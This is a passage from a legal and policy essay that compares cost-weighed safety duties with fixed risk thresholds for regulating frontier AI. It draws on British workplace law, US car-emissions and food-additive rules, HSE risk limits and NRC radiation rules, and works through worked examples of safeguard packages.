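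The invented developer from the first section can apply this method to its two packages of safeguards. Package A costs $10 million and leaves a yearly risk of 0.001, while package B costs $100 million and leaves a yearly risk of 0.0002. If the disaster would kill 1,000 people and the regulator values preventing each death at $10 million, the harm is $10 billion.

Moving from package A to package B lowers the yearly risk by 0.0008. Multiplied by $10 billion, that reduction is worth $8 million a year, but the move costs an extra $90 million, about 11 times the benefit over one year. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer may refuse package B and release the model with package A.

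If the regulator values each death at $20 million instead, the harm comes to $20 billion and the benefit to $16 million. The cost is then less than six times the benefit, so the developer must buy package B. The developer must buy it if the harm is valued at $11.25 billion but not if it is valued at $10 billion, and nobody can value a catastrophe precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

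The period over which the benefit is counted matters just as much. If the extra $90 million is a single payment for safeguards that last two years, the benefit doubles and package B becomes compulsory even at $10 billion. If the developer retires the model after six months, the benefit halves and the cost is more than 22 times the benefit. AI companies replace their models often, so a developer could argue for a short period, but a regulator could answer that the next model will use the same filters and security.

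| Value of the harm | Years counted | Benefit of moving from A to B | Extra cost divided by benefit | With a factor of 10 | With a factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 | $8 million | 11.3 | A is enough | A is enough |
| $10 billion | 2 | $16 million | 5.6 | B required | A is enough |
| $20 billion | 1 | $16 million | 5.6 | B required | A is enough |
| $10 billion | 5 | $40 million | 2.3 | B required | B required |
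| $100 billion | 1 | $80 million | 1.1 | B required | B required |

The last row uses the $100 billion disaster from the discussion of the FRONTIER Act, where package A passed the bill's balancing test because the model brought in $1 billion of benefits a year. The British test gives the opposite result on the same figures because it compares the cost of the extra safeguard only with the risk that the safeguard removes. A developer therefore cannot cite its model's general usefulness to avoid paying for package B.

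An employer must also subtract its own gains from the cost, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which covers hazardous installations. Suppose the security in package B would save the developer $20 million in theft losses. The net cost falls to $70 million, which is less than nine times the $8 million benefit. Package B is then compulsory even in the case where the developer was originally excused.

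Supporters of the method can say that each of these assumptions is written down, so a regulator can reject it. That is an advantage over a company's unexplained assurance that it acted responsibly. But the company makes the first calculation, and it can choose a value of life and a period that excuse it from adding a safeguard. The burden of proof gives limited protection, because a court can weigh evidence about how long a safeguard lasts, but no evidence would settle the value of a life. A regulator could solve much of this problem by publishing the value, the period and the factor in advance.

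ETUI-REHS, a research institute of the European trade unions, objected in 2007 to weighing safeguards against their cost, because doing so assumes that above a certain cost a life is no longer worth protecting. The objection partly applies to fixed thresholds too, since a legislator who sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 has also decided that removing the remaining risk is not worth the cost. But the legislator makes that decision in public and does not pay for the safeguards.

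The choice of measures to compare can also decide the result before anyone does a calculation. ETUI-REHS criticised an English court's 2006 decision in R v HTM, which concerned workers using telescopic towers near overhead power lines. In its view, the court concentrated on the workers' failure to follow instructions and ignored shorter towers, a different site layout and different working hours. An AI developer could similarly compare only packages A and B, both of which it would add to a finished model, and never consider training the model without the most dangerous biological data.

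### Hidden calculations

Fraser and Bello y Villarino use the history of medical device regulation to argue that a law forbidding such calculations would fail. EU law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In 2010 the European Commission objected to the international risk management standard for devices because the standard treated that phrase much like the British test. The revised European version left no "room for economic considerations".

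Manufacturers still had budgets, and some consultants told clients who wanted to consider the economic impact of a risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Clients who followed this advice kept weighing cost against safety, but in files that the people certifying the device would not see. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that a strict ban on considering cost encourages companies to fudge their reasons, which is a poor basis for trust. Their evidence, which consists of consultants' advice and industry complaints, makes concealment plausible but does not establish how many companies did it or whether their devices became less safe.

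Assessors also needed a stopping point, and they came to accept "state of the art" safeguards as evidence that a manufacturer had done everything possible. The Commission's definition of the phrase, in its request for AI standards, does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. For medical devices, the phrase seemed to mean roughly good current industry practice.

That could be a weak standard for AI, because smaller companies would probably look to the largest ones for good practice. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which said it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted in order to keep up with OpenAI. If leading companies define the state of the art, a commercial decision by one of them can lower what the law requires of everyone. A duty that sounded stricter than the British one would then require only what competitors were already doing.

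Fraser and Bello y Villarino prefer an open judgment of reasonableness based on four factors from negligence law: how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what precautions cost, and how much they would reduce the usefulness of the activity. The last factor explains why no country limits cars to five kilometres an hour, although that would save lives, and why the maker of an electric surgical tool need not reduce the tool's power so far that it no longer works.

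The same balance can rule out a product. They write that it is "no good" putting a system into use after doing everything feasible if the remaining risk is still intolerably high relative to the benefits. Their position therefore differs from a purely qualified duty. They want reasonableness to determine how much a developer spends on safeguards, and a separate judgment about the remaining risk to determine whether anyone may use the system.

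They suggest the British standard as a "third way" between "as far as possible" and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". They think its weighting toward safety suits AI because AI carries some very unlikely but very grave risks, and some risk managers raise the disproportion factor steeply as the risk grows. The Parliament's phrase is practicable only if courts read it with the article's other references to reasonableness. The final Act left out the Parliament's requirement that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable, so courts have less basis for that reading.

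Engineers are an odd choice to decide what risk society should bear, and a company that pays for safeguards has an interest in resolving every doubt in favour of spending less. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept both objections. They answer that the law should resolve uncertainty in favour of caution, that people affected by a system should have a say, and that a regulator with political legitimacy should issue detailed guidance. Their case for a qualified duty therefore depends on a capable regulator, because without one the developer would apply all four factors to itself.

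### The British test and the AI Act

Teichmann goes further and argues that the AI Act already works much like the British standard. Safety engineers often divide risks into those that are intolerable, those that are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable, and those too small to need attention. Teichmann puts banned uses of AI in the first group, high-risk systems in the second and most everyday software in the third. He concludes that providers of high-risk systems must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate.

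This would make the duty workable, and the Act's call for an "appropriate balance" gives it some support. But the risk management article does not contain the words "grossly disproportionate" or "reasonably practicable". Teichmann also equates "as far as possible", a phrase from another article of the Act, with the British standard. The Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices in 2010.

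His account also gives two answers to what happens when the best available measures are not enough. At one point he writes that a provider should not deploy a system if even state-of-the-art measures leave an unacceptable risk. Later he imagines an AI that balances the load on an electricity grid and still has a rare fault that could cause a blackout. If nobody yet knows how to fix the fault, he suggests, the provider might argue that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable and "thus acceptable until new solutions emerge". Under the first answer, someone has to decide separately whether society can live with the blackouts, whereas under the second, the risk counts as acceptable because no fix exists.

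### The European Commission's case against Britain

A 1989 EU directive requires employers to keep their workers safe and healthy in everything connected with the job, and it does not mention practicability. Britain kept its practicability qualifier. The European Commission first complained in 1997, and in 2005 it asked the EU's highest court to rule the qualifier unlawful. The Commission lost in June 2007.

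The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both sides. The Commission argued that the directive on worker safety let employers escape responsibility only for unforeseeable or exceptional events, such as accidents that employers could not have avoided even with all due care. It cited the directive's preamble, which says that worker safety "should not be subordinated to purely economic considerations". It also pointed out that some earlier directives had included the words "reasonably practicable", and that the governments negotiating this one had rejected a British and Irish request to add them.

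ETUI-REHS's *The “reasonably practicable” clause*, published before the ruling, supported the Commission with a quotation from the grinding wheel case. One judge had said that courts should not read a qualifier into a law that protects workers, because legislators who want one have "found no difficulty" in writing it.

Britain replied that more detailed articles determined what the directive's general duty required, and that some related directives referred to practicability. It described its own system as "automatic" criminal liability with a narrow defence. It added that the threat of prosecution deters employers better than civil damages, because employers can insure against damages.

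The Commission lost mainly because it framed its case around responsibility after an accident, arguing that employers must answer for every accident whether or not they were at fault. The court found that the directive created a duty to provide a safe workplace but did not specify any form of liability. The refusal to add the British clause during drafting did not prove that negotiators wanted liability without fault. They had discussed the clause because common-law courts would read an absolute duty literally.

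The Commission's other argument concerned how much the employer had to do to prevent accidents. It called this duty absolute but accepted that some risk could remain, and even that an employer could find a risk too small to require any measures. Because the Commission had brought the case, it had to prove the breach, so it needed to explain what the duty still required. The court held that it had not done so clearly enough.

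Both sides overstated what the court had decided. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) said the court had upheld a key element of British law, and quoted the chair of the Health and Safety Commission as saying that Britain had "the best occupational safety record in Europe". That record cannot show what the qualifier contributed, because the mix of industries and the quality of inspection also affect accident rates. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007) reported that the ruling accepted financial limits on employers' duty. The court had ruled only that the Commission had failed to prove its case, and did not decide whether an employer may refuse a technically possible safeguard because of its cost.

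The court's adviser, Advocate General Paolo Mengozzi, had addressed that question. He recommended dismissing the case, but Old Square Chambers' *Being Reasonable* (2020) quotes him as saying that the directive's test was whether removing or reducing a risk was "objectively speaking, technically feasible". He wrote that the British test went beyond this because it required balancing costs even for risks that an employer could eliminate. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, took him to mean that any defence broader than technical impossibility conflicted with the directive. The judges neither adopted nor rejected that view.

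According to Stewart, Ireland had already redefined "reasonably practicable" in its 2005 safety statute to match the directive's exception for exceptional events, apparently to the Commission's satisfaction. The same phrase could therefore impose a stricter duty in Ireland than in Britain.

Mengozzi's distinction could matter again in disputes over AI, because the AI Act uses the phrase "technically feasible" rather than "reasonably practicable". A regulator who wanted to stop a provider from using cost as a defence could cite his opinion against Teichmann's reading. But the opinion does not bind the court, and the 1989 directive, unlike the AI Act, contains no instruction to strike an "appropriate balance".

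## The case for fixed thresholds

Supporters of fixed thresholds for AI argue that some of the harms they fear can't be remedied afterwards. When a factory machine injures a worker, a court can make the employer pay, and inspectors can demand a better guard before the machine injures anyone else. A qualified duty relies on this kind of learning. After an engineered pandemic, no court could compensate the dead, and a stricter duty would come too late to save them. Holding a model back for six months harms the people it would have helped, but the developer can end the delay by releasing the model.

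Feasibility also depends on choices the developer has already made. Suppose the invented developer from the first section needs nine months to build package B but has announced a release in three. Only package A is feasible by the date the developer chose. A duty to adopt feasible safeguards does not clearly include a duty to wait for them, although a strict court could reply that postponing the release was feasible too. Similarly, a company that put little money into safety research two years ago has fewer safeguards available today, so a qualified duty requires less of it. A fixed threshold stays the same regardless of the developer's release date or past spending.

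A fixed threshold can also make stopping the default. If a developer has to show that its model meets the limit, it must withhold any model whose danger it does not know. Under a qualified duty, ignorance can help the developer, because nobody can demand a safeguard against an unidentified danger. Critics of the companies' safety frameworks compare AI with nuclear power, where engineers understand a reactor well enough to argue that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. Nobody understands a frontier model in that detail. The critics want developers to state in advance the highest probability of each harm they will accept, and to stop if they cannot show that the risk is lower. They think a capability threshold is no substitute, because it does not measure how likely a disaster is.

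This argument works only if someone can estimate the risk at least roughly, which is discussed in a later section, and if the developer bears the burden of proof, as a British employer does.

Advocates of mandatory audits also argue that competition discourages caution. A company that suspects its new model is unsafe loses customers if it alone delays release, so even a cautious company has a reason to settle for the safeguards it has. These advocates want a government standard, an independent audit of the largest developers' models before release, and a regulator that could block a model that fails. If every major rival faces the same limit, each loses less by waiting, although developers in other countries could still gain. Under this proposal, the regulator could tighten or loosen the standard as evidence improves, so the threshold is fixed only in the sense that a developer cannot negotiate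 it when its own model is due for release.

The last argument is that fixed thresholds give companies more reason to invent safeguards. Under the test in the factory dust case, a measure becomes practicable once the industry knows of it, so a company that invents an expensive safeguard may create a new obligation for itself. If nobody can yet meet a fixed threshold, the company that invents a way to meet it can release its model while its rivals wait. Lawyers call such a limit technology-forcing. Advocates of AI audits say regulators in aviation, medicines and nuclear power set standards before the safety science was mature, and that those standards helped to produce it. Those examples do not separate the effect of the standards from everything else that changed. American car pollution is a better test, because Congress tried a feasibility standard first and an absolute one afterwards.

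### The 90% cut in car emissions

Under federal laws of 1965 and 1967, officials could set emission limits only in line with existing technology. Judge Harold Leventhal (1973) described progress under those laws as halting in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the main court decision on the limits that followed. The cabinet secretary in charge told Congress in 1967 that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until regulation gave it a pull. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls, and the case was settled. A feasibility standard would have given them a motive to delay, since officials could not require a device that nobody had developed.

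On 31 December 1970, Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed, and it set a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for 1976. Carmakers did not know how to build such a car, so Congress included what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if the suspension was essential to the public interest and the company had made every good-faith effort to meet the limits. The company also had to show that effective technology was not available in time, and a National Academy of Sciences study must not have indicated otherwise.

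Five manufacturers applied for the suspension, and EPA refused in May 1972 with little evidence to support its decision. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested 500 vehicles, but only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the law required cars to keep meeting them. EPA instead predicted emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for how much its emission controls would deteriorate.

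For Ford, EPA used factors of about 0.8, which implied that the cars would become cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. The choice could decide whether a car passed. One Chrysler test car emitted about 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, against a limit of 0.41. Its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles would be 0.22 grams with a factor of 0.8, which passes, or 0.68 with a factor of 2.5, which fails. General Motors had concentrated on a different type of catalyst from the one EPA thought best. EPA took General Motors cars with no catalyst and assumed that devices tested mainly on Fords would work equally well on them.

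The court sent the decision back, holding that the carmakers' tests showed the technology was not available and that EPA had not shown its prediction was reliable enough to outweigh them. To decide how much proof to require, Leventhal compared the two mistakes EPA could make. An unnecessary suspension would do little harm, because 1974 models already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. But if EPA refused a necessary suspension, the big three carmakers could have nothing they could legally sell. About one American job in seven depended on car production, and the court thought EPA would "undoubtedly never" use its theoretical power to shut the industry down.

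An EPA official had compared the same two mistakes and reached the opposite conclusion. If EPA wrongly refused the suspension, it could relax the limit later, but if it wrongly granted the suspension, it probably could not revoke it. Leventhal answered that relaxing the limit late would punish whichever company had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors, and cleaner cars of that period accelerated and started less well. Ford would therefore have retooled to build cars that drove worse, then had to compete with dirtier cars that the government had allowed at the last minute.

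The court also saw that a strict limit could increase pollution. If drivers disliked the 1975 models, they would keep their older, dirtier cars longer. An AI limit could have a similar effect if it kept a new model with good safeguards off the market while customers went on using an old one with poor safeguards.

EPA's *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* (1973) followed in April. *Time* reported that the agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, had given the industry its extra year but set interim limits for 1975. Carmakers met the interim limits by fitting most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into less harmful gases. Congress postponed the full limits again in 1974, during the oil crisis, and EPA delayed them further in 1975 over fears that converters would emit sulfuric acid. Congress rewrote the timetable in 1977.

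| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline implied by the 90% cut | 4.1 | 34 | About 4 |
| Original limits, due in 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | About 3 |
| Limits for 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Limits for 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Carmakers eventually met every emissions limit in the 1970 Act, but always after the deadline. The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six years late, with waivers for some models until 1983. The original limit for nitrogen oxides applied only from the mid-1990s.

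Most of the early gain came under the interim limits. According to an article in the Congressional Record, the 1975 converters achieved 83% of the final goal. That figure is probably measured from cars with no emission controls, because measured from the Act's own baseline, the interim limits required about 70% of the final reduction in hydrocarbons and 62% of the reduction in carbon monoxide. Carmakers installed the converters to meet limits that EPA had chosen because it thought they were achievable.

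The history still supports a weaker version of the claim about invention. Most new cars had converters within five years of the 1970 Act, after years of slow progress under the feasibility standard, and the interim limits existed only because Congress had set a much stricter target. But California's own stricter limits also put pressure on carmakers, and catalyst manufacturers had begun development before 1970. The absolute limit probably sped up this work, and a qualified limit determined how much of the resulting technology reached customers in 1975.

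Leventhal's comparison of mistakes leads to a different result for AI. He accepted a year's delay because a year of slightly dirtier air was a small and predictable harm. If an AI regulator wrongly relaxes a limit on catastrophic risk, the catastrophe may happen during that year, whereas wrongly refusing to relax it means that a company loses sales and the public waits for a product. Although the carmakers won the case, the court's reasoning therefore supports a stricter approach wherever the risk is catastrophic.

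### Union Electric and the power to close a plant

The 1970 Act also required states to clean up their air, using both kinds of duty. States had to meet "primary" standards, which protected public health, within three years, and "secondary" standards, which protected public welfare more broadly, within a "reasonable time". The House of Representatives had wanted the looser wording for both, but the Senate insisted on a fixed deadline for the health standards, whether or not polluters could meet it.

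Union Electric, which supplied power to St. Louis, tested that deadline. Missouri's plan limited sulfur dioxide from the company's three coal-fired plants in the area. The company obtained one-year exemptions from state and local authorities. When EPA told it in 1974 that its plants were breaking the limits, it asked a court to review EPA's approval of the plan. It argued that low-sulfur coal had become scarce, that no reliable equipment for removing sulfur existed, and that even unreliable equipment would cost more than $500 million.

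The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company in 1976. According to *Union Electric Co. v. EPA* (FindLaw), Congress expected some state plans to be infeasible when proposed, so neither EPA nor the courts could reject a plan for that reason. A state could force companies to develop new technology, even if it might lose an industry. In a footnote, the court observed that no plan is literally infeasible, because a polluter can always shut down. Similarly, an AI developer can withhold its model.

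The ruling was less harsh in practice because companies could plead infeasibility elsewhere. They could ask the state for lenient treatment when it wrote the plan, or for an exemption later. A governor could ask EPA to extend the deadline by two years, or to postpone a particular requirement by one year. When EPA ordered a polluter to comply, it had to allow a reasonable time and consider the company's good-faith efforts. The law allowed arguments about feasibility as long as they did not seriously delay clean air. An AI law could similarly let developers argue infeasibility while the regulator is setting a threshold, but not as a defence for releasing a model that exceeds it.

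Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but supposed that some government would find a reason to keep the plants running, because cutting off electricity to a city could damage public health more than the sulfur did. He thought Congress would have struck a different balance had it foreseen this "Draconian possibility". In 1977 Congress extended the deadline to 1982 for areas that had missed it, and to 1987 for some of them.

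### A wheel that could not grind

In the British grinding wheel case, the employer had no technical way to comply with the absolute duty and keep using the machine. Frost's wheel turned about 1,450 times a minute under a hood that left six or seven inches of stone exposed. The Court of Appeal's 1954 judgment records that even his own expert had no criticism of the machine when properly adjusted. The trial judge had found the wheel securely fenced, reasoning that a complete cover would make it useless. Lord Justice Somervell would have upheld that decision, because Parliament "cannot have intended to prohibit the use of rotating grindstones". The other two judges disagreed, and the House of Lords found for Frost the following year.

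A case note, *John Summers and Sons Ltd v Frost*, explains that the Lords limited the duty by treating a part as dangerous only if it was a reasonably foreseeable cause of injury. But employers had to foresee that workers would sometimes be careless, so a fast-moving stone easily met this test.

British factories kept using grinding wheels despite the absolute duty, which gave injured workers a strong claim to damages but did not remove the machines. That may be a tolerable result for a crushed thumb, since the employer pays and has a reason to take more care. A right to damages would be useless against a catastrophe that left few people to claim them and a company unable to pay. An absolute duty on AI developers would protect the public only if somebody enforced it before release.

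In a parliamentary debate, the Labour MP Niall MacDermot described how Parliament had dealt with machines that could not be both safe and useful. It started by requiring absolute protection and then made exceptions by regulation (Hansard, 1963). No guard can fully protect a worker from a circular saw, for example, so special rules described the guard that each woodworking machine needed, and an employer who fitted it was exempt from the absolute duty. MacDermot thought it was right to leave employers to seek exceptions, because they had every reason to ask the ministry for a workable rule if a duty was impossible. If the law began with no duty, he thought, the dangerous machines would stay in use while everyone waited for regulations.

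Officials had been drafting rules for grindstones for 14 years by the time of the debate. Hansard's *Abrasive Wheels* dates the start of the eventual rules to April 1971, 16 years after Frost's case. Grinding wheels still burst in 460 reported incidents in 1972, so the new rules did not quickly remove the danger.

Between 1946 and 1962 the House of Lords also narrowed the absolute duty, deciding that employers had to keep workers away from dangerous parts but did not have to stop machines from throwing things at them. A woman hit by a piece of wood and a man hit in the eye by pieces of his shattered drill both lost their cases. Factories had about 2,500 accidents a year of the kinds MacDermot wanted to cover. He attributed the rulings to the judges' misreading of a later amendment rather than to any reluctance to enforce a strict law.

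MacDermot asked Parliament to restore the wider duty, at least for shops, offices and railway premises. The Attorney-General replied that some machines would become "almost unworkable", and that nobody could list in advance all the machines that might eject something. MacDermot said he wanted a general duty precisely because nobody could write such a list. The House rejected his proposal by 180 votes to 133. His argument resembles the one for general duties in the previous section, except that he wanted the duty to be absolute. AI legislators could forbid unacceptable risk from any source and let a regulator define narrow exceptions.

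### The Delaney clause

American food law provides a clear example of an absolute limit. In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to show that food additives were safe, and a clause named after Representative James Delaney barred regulators from approving any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The clause did not let regulators consider the dose, the size of the risk or the additive's usefulness.

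The cases of two sweeteners show how much the clause's effect depended on having an alternative. In 1969 the government invoked the clause against cyclamate after it was linked to tumours in rats, and food companies could switch to saccharin. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, also after tests on rats. No other calorie-free sweetener was then on the American market, and diabetics and dieters protested. Congress suspended the ban within months, required a warning label instead, and kept renewing the suspension. Scientists later concluded that saccharin caused tumours in rats through a mechanism that does not apply to people.

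Pesticides caused a longer dispute. Regulators could weigh risks against benefits when they set limits for pesticide residues on raw food. But if processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the law treated it as an additive and the Delaney clause applied. The same chemical could therefore be legal on a tomato and illegal in tomato paste. In 1987, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called this the "Delaney paradox" and warned that the clause could keep out new pesticides with a tiny cancer risk while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use.

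EPA tried to soften the clause in 1988 by ignoring lifetime cancer risks below about one in a million. Kathleen Les, a Californian, challenged the policy with environmental and consumer groups and a trade union federation. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled for them on four pesticides. It held that Congress had written no exception for trivial risks and that only Congress could add one. Another appeals court had already refused an exception for a cosmetic dye with an estimated cancer risk of one in 19 billion.

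The ruling threatened dozens of pesticide uses, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause without a dissenting vote. The Food Quality Protection Act replaced the ban with a requirement of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from the residue, counting all the ways a person might be exposed to it. This helped farmers by allowing tiny risks in processed food, but it also protected consumers by ending most of the weighing of benefits for raw food, which made that test stricter. The act also generally required an extra margin of safety for children.

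In 1996 Congress therefore abandoned the limit of zero but kept a test based on safety rather than feasibility. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3 because of tumours in male rats, although the agency said the mechanism behind them did not occur in humans. Food companies had other red dyes, and Congress did not intervene.

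### When a limit holds

The limits that forced progress applied to problems someone was already close to solving. One test car had met the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits by 1972, and those limits took effect within about a decade of the Act. The nitrogen oxide limit was harder to meet together with the other two and took more than twice as long. The problem with Somervell's grindstone had no possible solution, because a wheel has to touch the metal it grinds.

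AI risks probably also differ in whether a demanding threshold would lead to better safeguards. Developers already have filters against weapons instructions and security against theft, and a demanding threshold could push them to improve both. No developer has a proven method for keeping control of a system much more capable than its makers, so a threshold for that risk might work as a ban of unknown length. Some supporters would welcome such a ban, but they could not cite the catalytic converter, which carmakers adopted to meet strict emissions limits, as a precedent for it.

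Carmakers also faced other companies that wanted to prove them wrong. Catalyst and reactor manufacturers ran 116 of the 500 vehicles in EPA's evidence, and they stood to sell millions of devices if the limits held. Honda developed an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter. AI developers, by contrast, control most of the models and data that an outsider would need in order to show that a better safeguard is feasible. Mandatory audits would reduce that advantage, but auditors are paid to test models rather than to sell safeguards.

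Governments relaxed limits when enforcing them would have taken away something people depended on, such as the car industry, a city's power supply or the only available sweetener. A limit on a new AI model is easier to enforce than those limits were, because customers can keep using the old model. That advantage disappears once hospitals or banks have built their work around the new one. A regulator that discovered an unacceptable risk then would be in the position Powell described, with legal authority to shut down a service it would hardly dare to interrupt. This is a strong reason to apply an absolute limit before release.

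The level of the limit matters too. The Delaney clause lost support because it treated a risk of one in 19 billion like a risk of one in a hundred. The 1 in 10,000 threshold in the invented example avoids this problem by permitting smaller risks. A ban on any model that could give a weapon-maker any help would repeat the problem, because it would cover models that help no more than a chemistry textbook does.

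Finally, the car limits survived repeated delays because Congress had written narrow relief into the law and EPA attached interim limits to it. Leventhal thought a limited exception made a strict rule easier to enforce. Legislators regulating AI could not simply copy a one-year suspension, because a disaster could happen during a year above the threshold. They could instead let a developer whose model fails the test offer it to a small number of vetted users, without publishing the model itself, for as long as that restricted use stays below the threshold. The developer would earn some revenue and learn how the model behaves, but would still need a better safeguard before selling the model to everyone.

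## The case for a fixed minimum with a duty to do more

Some safety laws combine an absolute duty with a qualified one. Everyone must reach a fixed minimum level of protection, whatever the cost or difficulty, and then keep reducing the risk as far as is reasonable. The argument for combining them is that the minimum can stop a dangerous release, while the qualified duty keeps safeguards improving.

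The invented developer from the first section illustrates both effects. Package B leaves a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of disaster, C leaves 1 in 10,000 and D leaves 1 in 20,000. The table assumes a limit of 1 in 10,000 and a reasonable price for each package.

| Best package available | Absolute duty alone | Qualified duty alone | Fixed minimum with a qualified duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Withhold the model | Release with B | Withhold the model |
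| C | Release with C | Release with C | Release with C |
| D | C is enough | D required | D required |

The combination keeps the main drawback of an absolute duty, because the public goes without the model in the first row. But it lets legislators set a looser limit than they would want if the limit were the only protection. They can reserve the limit for risks that almost everyone finds intolerable and rely on the qualified duty for the rest, which avoids the mistake of the Delaney clause.

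Article 9 of the EU's AI Act formally combines a fixed minimum with a duty to do more, although the provider usually decides first what risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's test for verifiers has no fixed minimum, because large enough benefits can outweigh any risk. The most developed examples of this combination come from British workplaces, nuclear power and American air pollution law.

### Britain's limits on tolerable risk

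In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE explained why it combines rules. It found a fault in each of three simple rules. A fixed limit can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits puts no upper bound on risk. Requiring the best technology everywhere ignores cost, and would make furniture factories install the clean-room equipment used in medicines plants.

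Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides risks into three bands. It treats a risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and would in principle rule out the activity unless someone can make it safer. Between that limit and a second, much lower one, people may run the risk only if they keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Below the lower limit, HSE usually asks for nothing more, although employers must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

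The upper limit is a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public exposed to a risk that others impose. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. A worker who spent 40 years at the upper limit would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. The consultancy Risktec explains that HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it roughly matched the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing, so the figure looks lenient for other industries.

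These limits are weaker than they look. HSE calls them guidelines, allows exceptions for "exceptional reasons", and says they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 389,000 in services. Most of the pressure on employers therefore comes from the duty to do what is reasonably practicable.

When HSE wrote, British rules on hazardous substances combined a binding minimum standard with a duty to do more. For substances that can cause cancer or asthma and have no known safe level, the regulator set a maximum concentration in workplace air. Employers were not allowed to exceed it, and they had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. The regulator set each maximum at a level that was reasonably practicable for the work where exposure was hardest to control, so few employers would have found it impossible to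 meet. Employers who could control exposure more easily had to go lower.

#### Limits for disasters

A limit on each person's risk would do little about AI catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 1,000 people at random in a country of 330 million. Each resident's risk of dying in it is 1 in 1.65 billion a year, far below the level HSE considers broadly acceptable.

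HSE therefore has a separate limit for disasters. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated chance for a single major industrial activity exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames. Ministers judged the risks there to be just tolerable after improvements. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar number of victims but does not specify a probability.

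Package B is exactly at HSE's limit for 50 deaths. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would have a limit of 1 in 100,000, and even package D would fail. HSE designed its limit for chemical sites and similar installations, so a legislator writing an AI law would need to justify a new figure. The legislator would also have to decide what the limit covers. HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls on one site as a single activity. If an AI law instead applied a limit of 1 in 5,000 to each model, a developer with ten models could run a combined risk of about 1 in 500.

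### Radiation limits and the duty to go lower

American radiation rules pair a legal limit with a duty to stay well below it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits workers' radiation dose to 5 rem a year. The limit for the public is 0.1 rem, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray, according to McDermott (2026) in *Nuclear regulators want to eliminate a foundational safety principal*. Power plants, hospitals and universities that use radioactive material must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA.

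The NRC needed both rules because it assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level. On that assumption, a worker who receives 4.9 rem is hardly safer than one who receives 5.1, but the 5 rem limit alone would not require anyone to reduce the first worker's dose. The NRC has considered relying on pass-or-fail limits and concluded that the science does not support them. A 2020 analysis it cites suggested that a safe threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, far below the legal limit.

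ALARA also made a lenient limit easier to defend. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent scientific body, has recommended limiting workers to an average of 2 rem a year since the early 1990s. The NRC kept its limit of 5 rem, partly because workers already received much less than that and new rules would be expensive.

#### The NRC's plan to drop ALARA

In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping the dose limits and removing ALARA. The proposal followed an executive order from President Trump, who wants more nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres. In late August, Brumfiel (2026) still described it as a plan in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. In March the NRC had already approved a rule for new reactor designs that leaves out ALARA (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

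According to the NRC, nobody knew when to stop, because "reasonably achievable" gradually came to mean that plants should use any available way of reducing doses, however small the gain. Inspectors could also enforce the duty inconsistently. The NRC had published a monetary value for avoided radiation, but many companies spent well above it. AI legislators who set an official value may likewise find that it doesn't settle how much a developer must spend.

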